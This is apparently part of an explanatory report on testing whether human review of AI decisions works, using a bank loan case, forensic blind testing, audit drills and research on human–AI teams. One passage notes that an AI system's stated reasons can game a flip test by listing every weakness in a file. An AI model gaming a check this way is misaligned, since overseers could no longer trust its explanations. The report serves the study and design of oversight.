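The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, disguises its tests as ordinary casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff submitted 973 mock samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. The laboratory could count these because it encouraged analysts to report their suspicions. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), an analyst who correctly identified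 a test received a gift card, and one who wrongly reported a real case as a test paid the director a dollar. A bank could easily copy this approach.

Recognising a test seems to affect examiners' answers. In a 2025 analysis of the Houston data, firearms examiners who realised that a case was a test were 43.5 per cent more likely to call the evidence "inconclusive". The analysis covers only 11 examiners, other researchers dispute it, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation. Still, it suggests a way to game a test. Examiners do not treat "inconclusive" as a wrong answer, and a credit officer could similarly refer every suspicious file to a colleague. The organisation should therefore count referrals separately from catches.

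Realistic tests take work to make. One Houston examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old, and the laboratory's quality staff have been trying to make bullets look as though they had passed through a person and hit a wall. Blind testing also requires case managers to act as intermediaries between the people requesting an analysis and the analysts, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*. A bank that assigns files from a central queue already has a similar arrangement.

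### Looking again at what reviewers accepted

Planted errors can't show how many natural errors get through, so someone has to re-examine real cases, especially those where the reviewer agreed with the AI. The second reviewer should see the original documents but neither the AI's output nor the first decision. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced this kind of blind review for firearms evidence, so that the second analyst does not know what the first one found.

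The number of files checked matters more than the percentage. The EDPS checklist gives 10 per cent of decision logs as an example. At each of the two sites, a 10 per cent sample of the 950 accepted outputs would be 95 files, with about 1 error at site A and 5 at site B. Chance could easily produce that difference. A sample of 300 from each site would contain about 3 errors at site A and 15 at site B, which is just enough to tell the sites apart.

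The second reviewer makes mistakes too. If she gets 5 per cent of files wrong, she will wrongly dispute about 15 of site A's 300, and site A will look worse than site B really is. A third person, who doesn't know which opinion came from whom, should settle the disagreements. At ten minutes a file, the second review of those 300 files takes 50 hours, not counting the time needed to settle disputes.

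A second review may also reveal that a patient needs treatment or that a defendant is in jail by mistake. The organisation must then reopen the case, so it should do these reviews within days rather than save them for an annual report. An outsider should draw the sample and assign the reviewers, because managers could make the results look better by choosing easy files or a friendly colleague.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

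An organisation can test how reviewers do without the AI by hiding its recommendation in a random share of cases while the software stores it, as researchers did with judges in Dane County. If the organisation later learns the right answers, it can compare people alone, the AI alone and both together on similar cases. It would need about 450 cases in each group for a good chance of detecting the bank's difference between 85 and 91 per cent. The comparison is harder in bail and lending, because nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released, or whether refused applicants would have repaid a loan.

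Hiding the AI's output is defensible only while it is unclear whether the output helps. If a hospital already knows that its AI finds cancers its doctors miss, hiding the output to collect evidence would harm some patients. A safer design has the doctor record her own decision before she sees the AI's, so every patient still benefits from both. Her first answer may be less careful if she knows that help is coming, which would make unaided doctors look worse than they are. The EDPS also recommends periodically testing operators without the system. Using closed cases for these tests would show whether operators' skills are fading without putting anyone at risk.

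Reviewers can spoil the comparison by looking up the hidden score in another program, although access logs can reveal this. They may also take more care when they notice that the score is missing, and there is no way to hide its absence from them.

### Review time and later outcomes

Software can easily record review time, but the time means little without the share of errors that reviewers catch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how the two are connected through an experiment in which an AI model checked drafts based on company accounts. Some drafts contained one planted wrong figure, and the model could look up the original accounts one line at a time. It caught about a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error.

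The experiment had no human participants, but it suggests that review time is a less useful measure than whether the reviewer opened the document that would have exposed the error. Moreau's 41-second review is suspicious, but her failure to open the link to the scanned form explains her mistake.

Almost all of the AI's reviews checked either everything or nothing, so the average number of checks described hardly any of them. Average review times can mislead in the same way. The ICO describes recruitment managers who weigh up a successful candidate's whole profile but reject another with one click because of a low score. A bank should therefore report review times separately for approvals, refusals and overrides. It should use these times to plan workloads and not to rank staff, because reviewers can inflate them by leaving files open and constant timing is a form of surveillance.

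Only follow-up shows what happened to people after the decision. It is slow, and it requires a lender to keep its logs well beyond the AI Act's minimum retention period. Linking old decisions to health or criminal records also intrudes on people's privacy. The lender should decide in advance which outcome to count and when to stop counting, because if it chooses the period afterwards, it can stop before most defaults occur.

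### Testing the record

An organisation can test its audit trail by having an outsider arrive unannounced, pick old decisions at random and try to reconstruct each one from the records alone. In a post on a European Commission discussion forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Thokozile Phiri suggests asking whether a hospital can still show what a clinician saw when she overrode an AI six months ago, how confident the system appeared, which version produced the recommendation, and whether she could still intervene. One reply points out that what was on her screen existed only at that moment, so later paperwork cannot recover it if the software did not capture it then.

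Auditing records for missing fields, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests, is easier but weaker, because a field can be filled with a false reason, such as "short credit history". Even a fluent reconstruction of what happened may be wrong. Seeded cases solve this problem because the testers know what went wrong in them. If they plant a form with the figure 2,510 and a model input of 2,150, an outsider who hasn't been told about the discrepancy should be able to find it in the record.

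At two hours each, 60 reconstructions take 120 hours. They also expose private files to an outsider, who must be bound by confidentiality and should see names only when she needs them. Staff may tidy the files once they know which ones she has chosen, so she should copy them on the day she draws the sample and not ask staff for explanations until she has finished.

A drill that starts from the log can't find a decision that nobody logged. To find those, an auditor has to start from the effects, such as refusal letters, biopsies, payments and jail admissions, and trace each one back to an entry. Comparing totals is not enough, because a duplicate entry can make up for a missing one. If 300 randomly chosen letters all have an entry, probably fewer than 1 per cent of letters lack one. The bank could defeat this test by supplying a list of letters generated from the log, so the auditor should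 get her list from the firm that posts the letters.

Such a gap can become large, as it has at US airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires airports to submit their officers' scores on projected threats every month. *Aviation Security*, a report by the federal auditor GAO, found that nearly 14 per cent of airports submitted no scores in fiscal year 2013, and that TSA had no process for checking. Some airports had no flights for part of the year, but TSA could not say how many. Some new X-ray machines produced no scores for a long time because incompatible software kept the test off. GAO did not publish the scores, partly because they were sensitive and partly because the data were unreliable. According to GAO, TSA also found the pass rates from one of its own undercover programmes unreliable.

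The auditor can run the flip test on the recorded reasons for a sample of refusals, and rerun the same cases unedited for comparison. The test takes little computing, though an expert has to check the edits, and nobody's treatment changes because the test uses copies. A system can score well by listing every weakness in the file, since removing them all would reverse almost any refusal. The auditor should therefore report the number of reasons beside the flip rate.

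She can't rerun an officer's decision, but she can test officers as a group. She gives half of them an invented file with a 14-month credit history and the other half the same file with a 60-month history. If both halves refuse equally often, credit history isn't causing their refusals, even if they all write it down as the reason.

### When reviewers dispute the weighting

Some overrides that look like mistakes are disagreements about values. Suppose the cases are biopsies, and that in 30 of site B's 47 overrides of correct outputs, the doctor accepted the estimated risk but the patient did not want the procedure. Excluding those 30 cases lowers the false-override rate to 17 of 920, or 1.8 per cent. The catch rate is still 6 per cent, because the reviewers missed 47 of the 50 wrong outputs, and disagreements about values don't explain why they accepted those factual errors.

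No seeded case can have a known right answer about how much liberty or safety should count. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, make the same point about fairness, which has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. An organisation can, however, test whether a dispute reaches the people who set the weights. A hospital could decide in advance that its clinical committee must review the threshold after 20 overrides in a quarter for the same value reason. The evidence would be a dated decision with reasons and, if the committee changed the threshold, a change in the weights inferred from later cases. Keeping the old threshold is a legitimate result as long as the committee has considered the overrides.

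This takes a few meetings a year. The committee could game it by reapproving the old threshold each time with a one-line entry, and doctors could game it by agreeing to cite the same reason. Doctors' overrides reflect their own values as well as their patients', so the committee should hear from patients before it changes a rule that applies to all of them.

### What the programme costs

Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast tests like these with checklists, which are cheap but may certify oversight that doesn't work. Testing takes money and expertise, its results may not apply in other settings, and it is unclear how often to repeat it. They suggest combining the two, with an organisation testing its reviewers if the checklist leaves doubt. But Moreau's bank could have ticked every box, so passing the checklist is a poor reason to skip the test.

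Reviewing 12,000 cases a year at ten minutes each takes a site 2,000 hours. The 60 seeded cases, 300 second reviews and 60 reconstructions would add 180 hours, or 9 per cent. A lender with 1,000 cases a year spends only 167 hours on review, so the same programme would more than double its review time. Small organisations would need to share test cases and auditors, or accept wider margins of error.

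| Part of the claim | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The record allows reconstruction | Every field has an entry | An outsider reconstructs random old decisions without help and finds the planted faults |
| The log contains every decision | The totals match | Letters, payments or jail admissions from an outside source all trace back to an entry |
| The reasons are faithful | Experts find them convincing | Removing the stated grounds reverses the decision far more often than an unedited rerun does |
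| The reviewer can act | A job description grants the authority | Overrides of seeded cases stop the letter, order or payment in time |
| Reviewers catch errors | An override rate, training certificates or review times | A high catch rate and a low false-override rate on realistic seeded cases, and few errors in a blind second review of accepted outputs |
| Review improves decisions | Fewer errors than a system that is always wrong | People and AI together beat the realistic alternative, both in normal use and in a simulated breakdown |
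| Value disputes reach the people who set the weights | Overrides logged as "professional judgement" | Repeated overrides lead to a dated, reasoned decision on the weights, and later cases follow it |

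## Does a human veto improve decisions or only shift the blame?

In the loan example, the bank could blame Moreau for the wrongful refusal. She had the power to approve the loan, and the log shows that she accepted the refusal after 41 seconds. But she was not the one who misread the income or designed the screen that hid the scanned form. Critics of human oversight think reviewers typically prevent few errors and take the blame for the rest.

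### The case against relying on a reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some protect officials' discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches works, because most research shows that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Agencies also adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

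Green's second objection is that a promise of human review lets agencies adopt systems they should reject. If a system needs many overrides, he argues, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling, which approved the use of a risk score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show it to judges if it may never change one.

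Some of Green's evidence only weakly supports his conclusion. He counts it as harmful that judges often detain defendants whom a tool would release, but some of these judges may give more weight to public safety. His stronger evidence comes from studies in which judges were harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

When an automated system fails, an operator who had little control over it may take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed operators who had shut off cooling pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

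Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man solely because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technician could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had worked for months before the public heard of it. Her cases are famous accidents, so they show how operators come to be blamed but not how often.

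Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". A remotely controlled robot has an actual loop, in which information travels from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the motors, but a loan decision has no such return path. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" only receives information, so the phrase could describe an officer who must approve every loan or one who gets a weekly email. Wilson and colleagues compare this vagueness to greenwashing and recommend asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for that effect.

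They do not measure how often companies mislead people with the phrase. But the In-Mind article *Human oversight of AI* reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved. The bank could truthfully tell customers that an officer reviews every refusal, and they might trust the bank more as a result, even though the officer's review missed a plain error.

### What happens on average

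The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale, the paper expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. A difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

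| People and AI together, compared with | Average difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| The better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The better of the two, in decisions | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| The better of the two, in creating content | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

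In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, as a reviewer with a veto does. Having a person decide helped when people were better at the task than the AI and did harm when they were worse.

In one set of experiments, human involvement worsened an AI's results on one task and improved them on another. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time on both. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, while people who identified birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

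The overall loss depends on which studies go into the average. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. But it returned in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger update covering 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Because the update excludes simple predictive models, it is more relevant to the language model's summary that Moreau read than to the bank's risk score.

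The experiments may underestimate what reviewers can learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment had 30 cases in one session with no practice, and only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants had this feedback and the AI's explanations, the human and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31.

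The gain of 0.30 is uncertain (interval −0.18 to 0.48), and no experiment compared the same task with and without feedback. Feedback is also hard to provide for many of the decisions this report covers. A radiologist can learn what a biopsy found, but a judge can't learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and a credit officer can't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

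### When reviewers know something the system does not

Reviewers can also do a great deal of good in some settings, even if an average hides it. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to find fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, charged those who did not reply and began taking money from their wages. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93 per cent of the software's accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewed them.

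Cutting an error rate from 93 per cent to 44 per cent takes a very effective reviewer, even though 44 per cent is still terrible. Of 100 accusations by the software, 7 would be right. If the reviewer upheld all 7, a 44 per cent error rate means that she also upheld 5 or 6 wrong ones and rejected the other 87 or so. She would have caught about 94 per cent of the wrong accusations, and more if she also rejected some of the 7 correct ones. This assumes that the reviewed cases were like the others, which may not be true.

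Michigan should have withdrawn the software, as Green could reply, but somebody had to discover the fault first. A reviewer who rejects nine accusations in ten has good reason to report a fault, but an agency can't count on reviewers to notice one. In the heart-sound trial, most participants failed to notice ten wrong outputs in a row.

Reviewers who have information that an algorithm lacks do not always improve its decisions. Lenders who knew their obscure customers improved on a credit model, and child-welfare staff who could see a family's true history resisted faulty scores. Bail judges also had extra information, but most of them used it badly. An organisation that defends its veto by citing what its reviewers know should therefore identify that information and test whether they use it well.

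### Who gets the blame from a complete record

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, news programmes showed a video of the safety driver looking down just before the crash, and the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was switched off while it drove itself. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Both the video and the investigators' data were accurate, but the public saw the evidence about the driver first.

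Moreau's log has the same weakness. It describes her conduct in detail and leaves out most of the bank's:

| Entry in the log | What it suggests about Moreau | What the bank should also record |
|---|---|---|
| 41 seconds on the file | She was careless | The length of her queue and any time target |
| Link to the form not opened | She ignored the evidence | Who approved the screen, and how often other officers open the link |
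| Accepted the refusal | She failed to use her authority | How managers treated officers who overrode the model |
| Misread income | She should have noticed | Earlier scanning errors, and who knew about them |

If the record included only the first column, it would show Moreau's fault but not the bank's, even if it were complete and unaltered. The bank decides what to log, so a regulator or court may have to require it to include the last column.

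Blaming the wrong person also leaves the fault in place. Crootof and colleagues describe the collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain* in 2017, which killed ten sailors. Neither helmsman realised that the wrong station was steering the ship, because the notice showing which station had control was so small. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

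### How fear of liability changes a veto

A reviewer who expects blame may use her veto to protect herself. Let q be the probability, in her judgement, that the AI is wrong. Suppose she would suffer blame B_O for overriding a right output and B_A for accepting a wrong one. By the same reasoning that gave the treatment threshold in the first section, she protects herself best by overriding only when

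q > B_O / (B_O + B_A)

If a doctor wants to minimise blame, and accepting a wrong AI output brings as much blame as overriding a right one, she overrides once she is more than 50 per cent sure that the output is wrong. If overriding a right output brings five times as much blame, because she rejected it alone and in writing, she waits until she is 83 per cent sure. She would then accept an output that she is 70 per cent sure is wrong.

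Liability law can encourage doctors to defer to AI or to override it. Courts usually judge a doctor accused of negligence by the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would do. Crootof and colleagues wrote in 2023 that using AI was still far from being part of that standard. They cite research in which potential jurors did not hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice that departed from standard care. Doctors therefore had little legal reason to defer to AI at that time. Crootof and colleagues also cite Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, who warn that liability law could lead doctors to rely too much on AI once it outperforms them. This becomes more likely as AI use becomes normal practice.

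These sources cover legal rules and jurors' opinions, not what doctors do. The closest behavioural evidence in the three domains comes from elected bail judges. Just before an election, they were more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, though they feared voters rather than lawsuits.

A hospital could promise not to punish a doctor for a reasoned override that turns out badly, but the patient could still sue. Complete immunity would go too far, because it would also protect a doctor who never looked at the file. Green proposes reducing operators' accountability depending on whether the agency should have used the system and whether anyone could reasonably have overseen it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also argues that the law should assign responsibility according to how each arrangement works, since many failures are outside the human's control.

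### Reviewers who seldom decide alone

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and the plane stalled. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. Elish cites the suggestion that their loss of manual skill was a main cause of the crash.

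That cause can't be isolated in this accident, because the aircraft also gave confusing signals. At one point the stall warning stopped because the angle was too extreme for the computer to accept, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. An organisation may therefore reasonably accept some loss of skill, but it should not then rely on the people who have lost that skill to take over in an emergency.

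The best medical evidence is the Polish study described earlier, in which experienced endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth after their centres adopted AI. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that beginners who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. A junior radiologist who has never read scans alone has little independent judgement with which to check the AI's output. Her hospital's veto could therefore become less valuable as experienced staff retire, even if the software never changes.

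### Reasons for a veto other than accuracy

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a human can play in an automated decision. Some have nothing to do with accuracy, such as respecting the dignity of the person affected, giving reasons, accepting responsibility or slowing the process down. They argue that lawmakers should state which role they want, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the human is fulfilling it.

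One argument from dignity, made by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, is that those who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. Unlike a juror, a machine could never become a defendant. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), by the same scholars, adds that this exchange of roles makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because of the ends it serves, which AI judges might achieve in other ways.

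Even if the argument from dignity succeeds, it doesn't justify Moreau's review, because she never heard from the applicant. The bail judges who decide from a report before a five-minute hearing do little better. A bank that wants a veto to protect applicants' dignity would have to show the applicant the figures, let her respond and answer her. In Moreau's case, that would also have exposed the misread income.

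Such hearings may reduce accuracy. Suppose, as in the last section's example, that a bank's AI makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases on its own and 90 with human review. The extra 40 errors also harm people, so the bank has to weigh that harm against the value of being heard. Letting applicants choose whether to have a hearing would limit the extra errors, though Green warns that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for one.

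A court could allow for mercy by giving judges a one-way veto, which lets them release someone the system would detain but not the reverse. The court would have to check who benefits, since judges may show more mercy to people who resemble them. Judges would also lose the power to detain a dangerous defendant whom the system had wrongly scored as safe.

### Making the institution answer for the system

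Green proposes that government agencies follow a two-stage process instead of relying on individual reviewers. An agency would first publish a written case for using the algorithm, with experimental evidence that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. He models the process on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for instance by checking overrides for racial differences.

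Requiring public approval puts responsibility on the people who chose the system, as some financial supervisors also prefer. But a council can approve a report as carelessly as a credit officer approves a refusal. Green demands evidence that human oversight works, yet he offers none that public approval reduces harm. Monitoring aggregate results would also miss a single applicant whose income was misread. In-Mind's article treats the reviewer as one part of a wider system of risk management, which allows for both individual review and institutional oversight.

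### When the system is better than the expert

Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those. If the AI improves to 99 per cent, they disagree in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the doctor is right in fewer than one. If she overruled the AI whenever she disagreed, she would introduce about 25 errors for each one she corrected.

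A narrower veto would let Moreau overrule the AI only when she can identify a relevant fact that it lacks or has wrong. She could correct the income and rerun the model, which would then have approved the loan, but she could not reverse a refusal on general doubt alone. This limit would exclude some useful knowledge that doesn't fit into a form, and staff might alter inputs to get the result they want. The bank would have to check a sample of corrections and keep someone with the power to suspend the whole system if it broke down.

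Green would base the choice to automate a decision on how much discretion it needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would let the algorithm decide most cases, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. When a decision needs a lot of discretion, he would keep people in charge even if the algorithm predicts well.

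Better prediction doesn't determine which values to apply, so a hospital could let the AI estimate risk while a committee keeps its veto over the threshold and the patient keeps the right to refuse a biopsy. The 2026 update gives this some support, since people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. But that is only a correlation. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.
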